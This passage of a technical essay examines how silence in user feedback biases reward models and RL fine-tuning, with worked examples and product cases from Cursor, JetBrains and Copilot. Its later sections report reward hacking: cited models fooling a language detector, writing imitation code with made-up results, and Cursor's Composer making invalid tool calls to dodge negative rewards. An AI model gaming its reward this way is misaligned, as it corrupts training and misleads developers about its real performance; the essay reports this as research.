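The comparison favored Elkan–Noto and BBE, because the team used true labels to decide when to stop training their classifier but did not do this for TEDⁿ. TEDⁿ was not always accurate. With a simpler network on the ten-category photographs, its error was 0.225, against 0.177 for BBE. KM2 and TIcE were given compressed versions of the images, and they do better on small tables of data. Bekker and Davis's survey cites a comparison on 11 datasets in which they were the most accurate.

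The errors are tiny for the film reviews, which look closest to chat answers. But a review contains its author's opinion, so a classifier can easily find a set of reviews that are nearly all positive, whereas an answer about spreadsheets contains no sign of whether its reader liked it. The experimenters also chose the labeled positives at random, so these errors were measured with SCAR holding.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses BBE to estimate the class prior for preference training, although its method would work with any estimator.

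In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) replace irreducibility with the assumption that two features are unrelated within one of the classes. Suppose a developer checks whether each answer contains a worked example and whether it names a source. Among disliked answers, each feature appears 20% of the time and both appear together 4% of the time, as expected if they are unrelated. Among liked answers, each appears 60% of the time and both appear together 50% of the time. If 40% of all answers are liked (η = 0.4), each feature appears in 36% of all answers and both appear in 22.4%.

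The developer now subtracts liked answers from the pool until the two features are unrelated in what remains. Subtracting a share of 0.3 leaves each feature in 25.7% of the remaining answers and both in 10.6%, but unrelated features would occur together in only 6.6%. Subtracting 0.4 leaves each in 20% and both in 4%, as expected if they are unrelated. The lowest upper limit the same features could have given is 0.45, because no combination of them pleases everyone.

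Hirose and colleagues report better estimates than existing methods. They also provide statistical tests of the assumption, and they say nobody has done this for irreducibility. For chat answers, the hard part would be finding two suitable features. Length and formatting, for example, are probably correlated in bad answers as well as good ones. The method also requires the thumbs-up answers to be typical of the liked ones.

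### When people react more to some answers than to others

Without SCAR, the upper limit can be wrong, as it is for the assistant with 500 factual answers and 500 chatty replies. Factual answers make up half of all responses and 88% of the copied ones, so the formula gives an upper limit on η of 0.5/0.88 = 0.57, which is below the true value of 0.65.

*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) addresses this by sorting the labeled positives into clusters. A developer could similarly estimate separate label frequencies for factual answers and chatty replies. If everyone liked some group of factual answers, people would copy 60% of that group, and that share would equal the propensity for factual answers. The chatty replies would need their own universally liked group. Propensity would also have to be constant within each cluster.

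Without any such assumption, we can infer from the log only that at least as many people like an answer as copy it. Approval could be anywhere from 30% to 100% for the factual answers and from 4% to 100% for the chatty replies.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate preference and propensity together, as ImplicitRM does. But the log contains information only about their product, and swapping the two values leaves the product unchanged, so the log alone can't determine which value is which.

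| | Like it | Copy it if they like it | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers, true values | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Factual answers, swapped | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Chatty replies, true values | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Chatty replies, swapped | 5% | 80% | 4% |

Both versions predict the same log, so they have the same likelihood however much data the developer collects. But a policy trained on the swapped version would learn to avoid the chatty replies that most people enjoy. The problem exists even when SCAR is true, because swapping the two functions then gives a world in which people like exactly 10% of every kind of answer, and only how readily they react varies from one kind to another.

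Many other pairs of functions give the same product. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* proves that the swap is the only ambiguity left if both functions are logistic, meaning that each converts a weighted sum of the same features into a number between 0 and 1. The paper chooses between the two versions by assuming that the preference function has the larger weights overall. This assumption picks the wrong version in the example, because the type of answer affects copying much more than it affects approval.

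*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) also finds that extra assumptions about the form of the two functions leave them identifiable only up to a swap. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) proves the same for two logistic functions, but shows that a response curve from psychometrics removes the ambiguity for almost all parameter values. That curve has a different form from the preference function, so the two can't simply be swapped. These results depend on choosing the right form for both functions, so they offer little help with neural networks, which can fit almost any split of the product.

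### Whether ImplicitRM can tell preference from propensity

ImplicitRM has this symmetry. Swapping the outputs of its two models also swaps the weights on "liked it but would not react" and "would have reacted but did not like it". The two losses swap values too, so their sum does not change. For the chatty reply that received no feedback, with a predicted approval of 0.8 and a propensity of 0.05, the swap would lower the preference model's target from 0.792 to 0.010.

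Wang and colleagues do not address whether the hidden share of approval can be estimated, either in their paper or in its appendix. Their proof that the loss is unbiased does not help, because it assumes the group probabilities are correct. The design of the two models can't supply the missing information either, since both are small networks of the same shape on top of the same frozen language model.

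The default language model was already a reward model, so its internal features should represent the quality of an answer well, which might help distinguish disapproval from indifference. But both small networks use those features, so the information about quality is not limited to the preference network. ImplicitRM also beat the naive method with Qwen3 and Llama 2 models, so its success does not depend on the default model.

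Under its formulas, though, the two networks would receive identical updates if they began with identical parameters, and both would end up predicting the square root of the reaction rate. Real networks start from different random values, but their first predictions are usually similar, so they may well end up near the same point. The square roots are 0.55 for the factual answers and 0.2 for the chatty replies, so the preference model would then rank the factual answers higher, just as the naive method does.

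This could account for some of ImplicitRM's advantage in R². The naive model that separated liked from disliked answers perfectly at c = 0.1 still had an R² of −0.62. Predicting the square root of the reaction rate instead would raise its R² to 0.06. That increase of about 0.7 is close to the gap of roughly 0.65 that Wang and colleagues report for UltraFeedback at the same label frequency. The match may be a coincidence, and taking a square root would not explain the safer policies, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A test in which propensity varied between kinds of answer would show whether ImplicitRM separates the two functions.

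### Information that does break the tie

A representative sample of disliked answers would solve the problem if SCAR holds for the liked ones. The classifier in the first example flagged 50% of all answers, 90% of the liked ones and 23.3% of the disliked ones. These rates fit together only if

η = (0.5 − 0.233) / (0.9 − 0.233) = 0.4.

This doesn't require a type of answer that everyone likes. A thumbs-down button provides examples of disliked answers, but people may use it only for the worst ones. If the classifier flagged only 10% of the thumbs-down answers, the same formula would give 0.5.

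A variable that affects reactions but not approval can also help. For example, the developer could show a more prominent copy button to a random half of users. The button can't change how much people like the answers, so any change in copying must come from propensity. This shows which of two fitted functions is the propensity, but determining the propensity's level requires a further assumption.

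For example, the developer might assume that the new button doubles the odds that a satisfied person copies the answer. The copying rate then rises by a factor of 2/(1 + e). If it rises from 30% to 37.5% for factual answers and from 4% to 7.6% for chatty replies, the estimated propensities are 0.6 and 0.05, which are correct. But if the developer had assumed that the button multiplies the odds by 2.5, the estimated propensity for chatty replies would be 0.21, and their estimated approval would be 19% instead of 80%.

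*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* relies on a list of the attributes that can affect propensity. Such a list is less helpful here because it would have to include the type of question, which may also affect approval.

### Asking the silent users

The most direct solution is to ask a random sample of people who did not react whether they liked the answer. In a large log with the same proportions as the thousand answers, 37.5% would say yes. With 400 replies, the margin of error is

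1.96 × √(0.375 × 0.625 / 400) = 0.047,

or about five percentage points. Adding back the answers with a thumbs-up puts η between 0.35 and 0.45 and c between 9% and 11%. No assumption about SCAR or universally liked answers is necessary.

Surveying each kind of answer separately also gives the propensities. Of the 480 chatty answers that received no feedback, people liked 380, or 79%. A survey with 400 responses about such answers would estimate that share to within four percentage points and put the propensity between 4.8% and 5.2%.

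These margins assume that everyone in the sample replies. If the developer asks 1,000 people and only 400 reply, 150 of whom liked the answer, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 75%, depending on the 600 who stayed silent again. A 90% reply rate would narrow the range to ten points plus sampling error. It is therefore better to ask fewer people and make sure most of them reply, perhaps by paying them, than to show a pop-up to everyone.

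Recommender researchers already have some data of this kind, such as Yahoo listeners' ratings of randomly chosen songs. The Microsoft search study used judges instead of asking users. Sampling error on its 53.2% success rate is only about two points, so the judges' mistakes are probably a larger source of error.

A survey goes out of date when the assistant changes. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) estimates the class prior in a new population from unlabeled cases there and older data from another population. The method also uses kernel embeddings, has an error bound that a developer can calculate, and matched or beat its competitors in the paper's tests. It could track η between surveys if the liked answers stayed much the same, but an update that changes the assistant's style would probably require a new survey.

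### Using actions that are probably bad

A learner that can try different actions has another way to interpret reactions whose meaning it doesn't know. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) consider cases such as a smart speaker that must learn how its owner signals pleasure or annoyance. After each action, the learner receives a signal but no reward. It learns a policy together with a decoder that translates the signal into a reward between 0 and 1.

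Simply maximising the decoded reward would fail, because a decoder that always outputs 1 would look perfect. Xie and colleagues instead maximise how much more decoded reward the policy earns than a policy that acts at random. If the signal depends only on whether the person approved, this difference equals

[V(π) − V(random)] × Δ.

V is the true average reward, and Δ is how much higher the decoder scores signals of approval than signals of disapproval. In the right solution, both are positive. But their product is also positive when the decoder inverts every signal, which makes Δ negative, and the policy is worse than random, which makes V negative.

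Assuming that random actions earn little reward lets the learner tell the two solutions apart. With ten possible actions, one correct, a random policy earns 0.1. The best policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the worst policy with a backwards decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With only two actions, a random policy earns 0.5 and both solutions score 0.5, so the learner can't choose between them. Xie and colleagues prove that their method works once it has enough data from random actions to rule out the backwards solution.

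In principle, this could show whether silence from a group of users is a good or a bad sign. But it would go badly wrong if the developer used an assistant's ordinary answers as the "random" policy. If people like 80% of those answers, the right solution scores at most 0.2 and the backwards one could score up to 0.8. The developer would need a comparison policy that gives answers most people dislike, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but would be unpleasant for customers in a real product. The signal would also have to depend only on approval, which rules out copying as a signal.

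## How errors about silence carry into reinforcement learning

A developer who can't estimate η or the propensities will train the policy on an inaccurate reward. The harm depends on how the error varies between answers. If silence shrinks every reward by the same factor, the best answer still earns the most. But if silence makes a worse answer score higher than a better one, RL will teach the policy to give the worse answer.

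### When every liked answer is equally likely to get a reaction

If c is the same for every answer, the policy with the highest average reward is still the one whose answers people like most. But the rewards are smaller, so the KL penalty has a larger effect unless the developer lowers β to match.

The size of this effect follows from the best policy under the penalty, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

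π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β).

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, 80% of people like one and 40% like the other, and β is 0.2. With the true rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. With c = 0.1, the rewards are 0.08 and 0.04, and the best policy gives the better answer only 55% of the time. Lowering β to 0.02 brings this back to 88%. A developer who doesn't know c has to find a suitable β by trial and error, and needs some way other than reactions to check which policy people like best.

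### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune their policies, rescales the rewards automatically. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight. If m is the average reward in the group and d is the standard deviation, an answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − m) / d.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

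Suppose the propensity depends only on the question. People copy 60% of the factual answers they like and 5% of the small talk they like. The reward is the copying rate that a reward model predicts. For each kind of question, the policy writes one answer that 80% of people like and one that 40% like. The factual answers get rewards of 0.48 and 0.24, and the small talk gets 0.04 and 0.02. In both cases, the better answer has an advantage of +1 and the worse one has −1. Any factor that all the answers to a prompt share multiplies r, m and d equally, so it cancels out of the advantage.

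This limits the damage from ranking factual answers above chatty replies that people like more. GRPO never compares the two kinds of answer if they belong to different questions. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also analyses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the average but does not divide by the spread. Under that variant, the factual questions here would influence policy updates twelve times as strongly as the small talk.

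The cancellation is only partial when the reward is the raw reaction, 1 or 0. Silence then changes how many answers earn a 1, not how much a reaction is worth. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the average difference in advantage between good and bad answers in a large group:

J / √(q(1 − q)).

J is the chance that a good answer earns the reward minus the chance that a bad one does, and q is the share of all answers that earn it. When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the gap between good and bad answers is J/√(q(1 − q)). If only liked answers draw reactions, J equals the propensity to react. For prompts where people like 60% of the answers, the gap is then 1.25 for factual questions, with a propensity of 0.6, and 0.29 for small talk, with a propensity of 0.05. Factual questions would therefore influence training about four times as strongly as small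 talk, which is still uneven but better than the twelve times without the division.

### Groups with no reactions

Raw reactions also leave many groups with nothing to compare. A user normally sees one answer, so suppose a developer shows eight answers to the same prompt to eight different people. If nobody reacts, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens if all eight people react. With η = 0.4, the chance of one or the other is:

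| c | Share of answers with a reaction | Groups with no usable contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 97% |

The chance that eight answers in a row draw no reaction is 0.96⁸, or 72%. At c = 0.1, the developer would need about 100 answers to each prompt to reduce that chance to 1.7%.

Most groups that contain a reaction contain only one. The answer that drew it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38, although people liked 2.6 of those seven on average. Because only liked answers draw reactions, these updates still move the policy in the right direction over many groups, but learning is slow.

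Training also gets less efficient as the policy improves. If people like all eight answers and always say so, the rewards are equal and training doesn't change the policy. If they react only 10% of the time (c = 0.1), 57% of such groups contain at least one reaction, and training pushes the policy towards whichever answers happened to get one. Rad and colleagues find that, late in training, the share of bad answers after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if every good answer earns its reward, but only to 1/t if some don't.

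Silence does less harm when it covers whole groups. If a developer got everyone's opinion on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest, c would still be 0.1, but almost every group with reactions would give a correct comparison. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a related result for a model learning to write short programs. Swapping passes and failures for every program in a tenth of the groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while swapping them for a tenth of the individual programs lowered it to 0.864.

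Flipping whole groups and flipping single programs change the average reward equally. But flipping a whole group only reverses the sign of its advantages, so on average 80% of the correct signal remains. Flipping single programs also changes the group's average and spread, which distorts the advantages of the other programs. The 0.864 figure comes from only two training runs, though a second model showed the same pattern.

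### What a learned reward model changes

Most developers would instead train a reward model on the log and use its scores in RL. The reward model can score all eight answers, including ones that no user has seen. Its scores are rarely identical, so silent groups disappear. A constant c also cancels under GRPO.

Silence then increases the amount of training data needed. With η = 0.4 and c = 0.1, it takes 16 times as many answers as with full feedback to estimate, with the same precision, how many people like a given kind of answer. A developer with a large log may have enough data.

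Chance silences average out with enough data, but if the likelihood of silence depends on the answer, it adds a fixed error to the score. The policy then gets the same error every time it writes that kind of answer, and can learn to exploit it.

### When the style of a reply affects reactions

Suppose an assistant can answer the same question in a friendly or a plain style. People like 40% of the friendly replies and react to 20% of the ones they like. They like 80% of the plain replies but react to only 5% of those. The friendly style therefore earns an average reward of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the plain style earns 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

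Comparing answers to the same prompt does not help, because both styles can appear among those answers. Knowing the overall label frequency does not help either. If the starting model uses each style half the time, people like 60% of its replies and react to 6%, so c is 0.1. Dividing the rewards by 0.1 gives an approval of 80% for friendly replies and 40% for plain ones, when the true figures are the reverse.

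The formula for the best policy shows how far training goes in the wrong direction.

| β | Friendly replies | True approval | Replies with a reaction | Approval if trained on true preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% | 6.0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 58% | 6.2% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 52% | 6.8% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 88% | 45% | 7.5% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 41% | 7.9% | 80% |

Lowering β made up for the small rewards when propensities were equal, but here it makes the result worse. The developer would have trouble noticing, because the share of replies that get a reaction rises as approval falls.

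GRPO's rescaling cancels a harmless constant, but it also magnifies small errors in the ranking, which removes most of the protection that a high β gives in this table. In a group with four friendly and four plain replies, the scores of 0.08 and 0.04 become advantages of +1 and −1, and a smaller gap would produce the same advantages. At β = 0.2, the best policy for those advantages would give friendly replies more than 99.9% of the time.

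The order would be right if people reacted to more than 10% of the plain replies they liked. Inverse propensity weighting would also correct the order, but only if it used a separate propensity for each style.

### A class prior that moves during training

The class prior η describes the current policy's answers, so it changes as the policy does. Xu and Denil kept η fixed in their experiments but suggest that a schedule of values or a running estimate might work better.

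Suppose a developer keeps retraining the reward model on the latest answers, using the PU risk with η fixed at 0.4. Under SCAR, with the log loss and unlimited data, each answer's score is the share of people who like it, multiplied by 0.4 and divided by the true η, capped at 1.

| True η | Score of an answer 50% of people like | Score of an answer 90% of people like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
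| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Early on, when people like only a tenth of the answers, the assumed share is too high. Every answer that at least a quarter of people like gets the top score, so the policy gains no reward by improving on a mediocre answer.

Later the assumed share is too low. The ranking doesn't change, and GRPO cancels the common factor, so the policy can keep learning. But the average score stays at 0.4 however good the answers become, so it can't measure progress. Once the true share reaches 0.8, not even an answer that everyone likes can score above 0.5. If the reward depends on passing that cutoff, like the one Xu and Denil used to check whether a score was reliable, no answer would then earn a reward. Du Plessis and colleagues proved this limit.

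The class prior η can also fall. As the assistant in the last example becomes friendlier, η drops from 0.6 to 0.4 while c rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so reactions rise from 6% of replies to 8%. A developer who assumes that c is still 0.1 will conclude that approval has risen from 60% to 80%, when it has fallen to 40%.

### Experiments with randomly missing rewards

The closest controlled experiments use tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The checker sometimes rejects a correct answer, a false negative much like an answer that a user approved of but didn't react to. It may also accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive. Researchers can find out which answers were correct, so they can measure how the errors affect the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors and concludes that their structure matters more than their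 rate.

Rad and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the case of a constant propensity. They used GRPO, with groups of eight and no KL penalty, to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They hid or invented rewards at random and averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Problems solved after training |
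|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The third row corresponds to c = 0.3. Hiding 70% of the deserved rewards cut the improvement from 8.0 points to 3.2 over the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the model would eventually catch up, since random errors change the speed of learning but not its final result. Their runs were too short to confirm this.

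Missing rewards did less harm here than false ones, but this may not hold for a chat assistant whose answers are mostly good. When 12.8% of programs are correct, the formula for the difference in advantage gives 1.56 for the third row and 0.68 for the fourth, which agrees with the experiment. When 80% of answers are good, it gives 0.70 and 1.26, so missing rewards become more harmful than false ones. A reaction is strong evidence when good answers are rare, but when most answers are good, training depends on clearly identifying the few bad ones, which silence doesn't do.

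The prediction that noisy training catches up also fails with a fixed KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy then settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with correct rewards. By their formula, if people like 40% of an assistant's answers at the start and it is trained on raw reactions with c = 0.1, approval settles at about 95% with β = 0.1 and about 51% with β = 1. With full feedback, it would approach 100% in both cases. A developer therefore can't assume that longer training will make up for silence.

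The evidence that training tolerates noisy rewards also comes from a narrow set of models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test when its rewards were completely random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Researchers disagree about the reason, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In another experiment in their survey, Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed.

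### Experiments where the error depends on the answer

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied false negatives that arise naturally. A standard checker had rejected 226,000 answers to mathematics problems. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases confirmed all but one. Most of the checker's mistakes came from differences in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% figure happens to be close to the 37.5% of silent answers that people liked in the running example.

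The team then ran GRPO with groups of eight answers on 5,000 hard questions. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer in about 50% of groups, but only about 35% actually had none. In the other 15%, the checker rejected every correct answer. These groups are like ones in which people liked some answers but nobody reacted. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to review the checker's rejections and restore the missing rewards.

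| Test, with Qwen2.5-7B | Checker alone | With reviewed rejections |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% |

Almost all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, which the team built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The false negatives seem to have done harm mainly on the kind of question where they were common. If silence works the same way, an assistant would improve least at whatever its users appreciate without saying so.

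In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) controlled which errors the checker made. They trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, on long sums with decimals and made the checker reject correct answers that used a common markup for formulas. Both models stopped using that markup and, after a delay, did about as well as with a correct checker. The team then made the checker reject every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. These errors also delayed training without ruining it. But if the checker rejects all answers on one subject, the model can't earn a reward on that subject and so can't improve.

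False positives were much more dangerous. When any answer containing "Certainly" earned a reward, the model added the word to mostly correct working, but its progress stalled early. When the rewarded word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

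Egashira and colleagues found that they could largely predict the outcome from how common the rewarded habit is at the start and whether answers with that habit are usually better or worse than average. Rewarding common habits that go with worse answers led to collapse. The friendly style has both features, since the assistant starts out using it half the time and people like it less.

### Why false negatives can be worse with human approval

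Silence produces false negatives, which mostly caused delays in these experiments. This might suggest that silence is fairly safe, but that conclusion depends on the tasks having answers that can be checked as right or wrong, as sums do. As long as there are no false positives, a wrong answer earns nothing, so false negatives can deny a correct answer its reward but can never make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one. When the checker rejected one format, the models could switch to another and still get the sum right.

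People disagree about replies, so some people like even the less popular style. In the example of friendly and plain replies, everyone who reacts likes the reply, so there are no false positives. Plain replies are more popular, but friendly ones still get more reactions, because 95% of the approval for plain replies goes unrecorded, compared with 80% for friendly ones. Switching to friendly replies because they get more reactions would therefore also give people replies they like less.

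Random errors are a poor model of mistakes about silence. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection to experiments that flip rewards at random, since real checkers follow fixed rules and repeat their mistakes. The paper tested wrong reference answers taken from the model's own errors. Gupta and Joshi report losses ranging from 1.5 points, when a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, to 9.8 points, when all were.

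Rad and colleagues also hid at most 70% of the deserved rewards, whereas a product with c = 0.1 loses 90% and many products lose more. Wang and colleagues' experiments with ImplicitRM don't test the harmful case either, because every liked answer in their simulation had the same propensity.

One technique does seem to transfer to feedback from silent users. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that estimates how often the checker rejects correct answers by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small model for a second opinion. When the rejections depended on the format of the answer, correcting for these errors raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. A survey of silent users could similarly estimate how often silence is misread.

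The correction has to come after GRPO rescales the rewards, or the rescaling would cancel it. A single error rate for all answers also wouldn't fix the order of the friendly and plain replies. The method failed on the wrong reference answers even when it used the true error rates.

### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model with a very low average error may still be unsafe to train on. The developer usually measures that error on answers from the starting model, and RL changes which answers the policy gives.

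Suppose people like 60% of an assistant's ordinary answers and react to one in ten of the answers they like. One answer in a thousand is in rhyming verse. People like only 10% of the verse answers, but they react to every one they like. The developer divides the reaction rates by 0.1, which gives ordinary answers the correct score of 0.6 but gives verse a score of 1 instead of 0.1. Averaged over the starting model's answers, the error is only 0.0009. Yet with β = 0.05, the best policy for these scores writes verse 75% of the time, and true approval falls from 60% to 23%.

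Regret is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier theory by Everitt and colleagues showing that a few situations with corrupted rewards can bring regret close to its worst possible value. The KL penalty offers some protection, since at β = 0.1 the policy would write verse only 5% of the time, but a developer who sees no problem in the average error has little reason to choose the higher β.

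Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. With user feedback, this means asking people about the new answers, because the log is misleading. In the verse example, the share of answers with a reaction would rise from 6% to 9%.

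## What products trained on user reactions have shown

Products show how real users react, which experiments with checkers and simulated users can't. Counting silence as a negative seems to work for code suggestions. In chat products, rewards based on user ratings have coincided with warmer or more flattering answers, but there is little sign that they became more useful. Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems. They rarely publish comparisons of different ways to treat silence, so a good result usually shows only that the training method as a whole worked.

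### Code suggestions

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on its users' reactions. The paper's simplified example of the reward has three values.

| What happens | Reward |
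|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| She rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If p is the chance that she accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is above zero only if p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only in that case. Rewards of 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection set the threshold at any other value τ. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

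Jackson and colleagues want to discourage all suggestions that users don't accept, and they do not separate dismissing a suggestion from simply typing on. Silence therefore appears to carry a penalty of 0.25. Some of these penalties will be wrong, because a programmer may like a suggestion and still type the line herself. If 80% of the programmers who want a suggestion accept it, at least 31% must want it for it to reach the 25% threshold. Tab would then withhold suggestions slightly too often, and programmers would have to type a little more.

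Under the same reward, even a chatty reply that everyone liked would earn 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20 on average, because people copy only 5% of the chatty replies they like. An assistant that could earn 0 by staying quiet would therefore learn not to reply.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the acceptance rate rose from 25% to 32%, 100 suggestions with 75 unaccepted would become 79 suggestions with about 54 unaccepted. That is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate, but the company gives no margins of error and no results for a different penalty on silence.

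Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. This speed matters because the training method requires reactions to the current model's suggestions. Cursor also doesn't have to rely on old estimates of how often people approve or react.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of the same idea. Its editor plugin records a rejection if the user makes other edits or does not press Tab within 10 seconds, so it could record one while someone is still reading a long suggestion. The team had too few real users to test this rule, so they had a language model score the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, but this does not show whether users who stay silent for 10 seconds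 disapprove of the suggestion.

### Ignoring a suggestion and dismissing it

At JetBrains, another maker of code editors, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues trained small classifiers to decide when to request a suggestion and whether to show it (*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, 2026). For training, they counted both ignored and explicitly rejected suggestions as negative. But to measure annoyance, they counted only explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape or moving the cursor, because a programmer who just keeps typing is less likely to be frustrated.

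In live tests with 157 to 278 users per programming language, hiding the suggestions that scored badly raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, although none of these declines was statistically significant. If the declines are real, the filter also hid suggestions that people would have used. The acceptance rate doesn't measure this loss, because it counts only the suggestions that users were shown. Users can't react to hidden suggestions, so JetBrains has to switch off its existing classifiers to collect unbiased data for new ones.

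*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft report, counts accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions separately. One experiment comes close to testing what an ignored suggestion means. When a programmer ignored a suggestion at the cursor, the editor sometimes showed it again in another form. When Microsoft stopped these repeats for a random group of users, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, while acceptances fell by only 1.5%, well within the margin of error of 5.9 points.

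Users apparently dismissed many of the repeated suggestions and accepted few, which supports reading their first silence as a "no". The evidence isn't conclusive, because they may have dismissed some out of irritation at seeing them twice.

Copilot's training takes its reward from a language model that grades each suggestion as a pass or a fail, rather than directly from users' silence. Microsoft revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds so that its grades would better match recorded outcomes such as acceptances and dismissals. Once the grader agrees reasonably well with users, it can also grade suggestions that nobody has reacted to. Its accuracy on those suggestions depends on how well the recorded outcomes represent them.

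### Why silence is better evidence for code suggestions than for chat

A programmer who wants a code suggestion has to press Tab to get it. Someone who reads a chat reply already has what she wanted, and pressing a feedback button afterwards helps only the developer. Users are therefore likely to react often to useful code suggestions and very rarely to good chat replies.

JetBrains users accepted 31% of the suggestions they saw. If people accept 80% of the suggestions they want, they wanted about 39% of all suggestions but only 11% of those they did not accept. In that case, silence is a fairly accurate negative label. In the earlier calculation for hearts at Meta, by contrast, users liked 40% of all messages and 39.9% of those without hearts.

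A missing reaction is also easier to interpret for Cursor than for a chat product, because their goals differ. Cursor's developers want to show fewer suggestions that go unused, and a suggestion goes unused whenever the user doesn't press Tab. Chat developers want useful answers, which can easily receive no reaction.

Acceptance is still an imperfect measure of good code. De Moor and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers accepted suggestions and put off checking them. Microsoft therefore also counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. This detects code that programmers quickly delete, but not bugs they find a week later.

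### How Composer avoided negative rewards

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can read files, run commands and change code by itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each version for serious regressions before releasing it.

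Doing nothing after Composer makes an edit means the opposite of ignoring a Tab suggestion, because the edit stays in place unless someone removes it. In a live test after this training, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the company does not report margins of error or explain what reward a task gets if the user says nothing.

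Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. An invalid tool call is a badly formed request to read a file or run a command, and Cursor had originally discarded any example that contained one. Failures with valid calls made similar attempts less likely, while discarded examples had no effect on training, so invalid calls became more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

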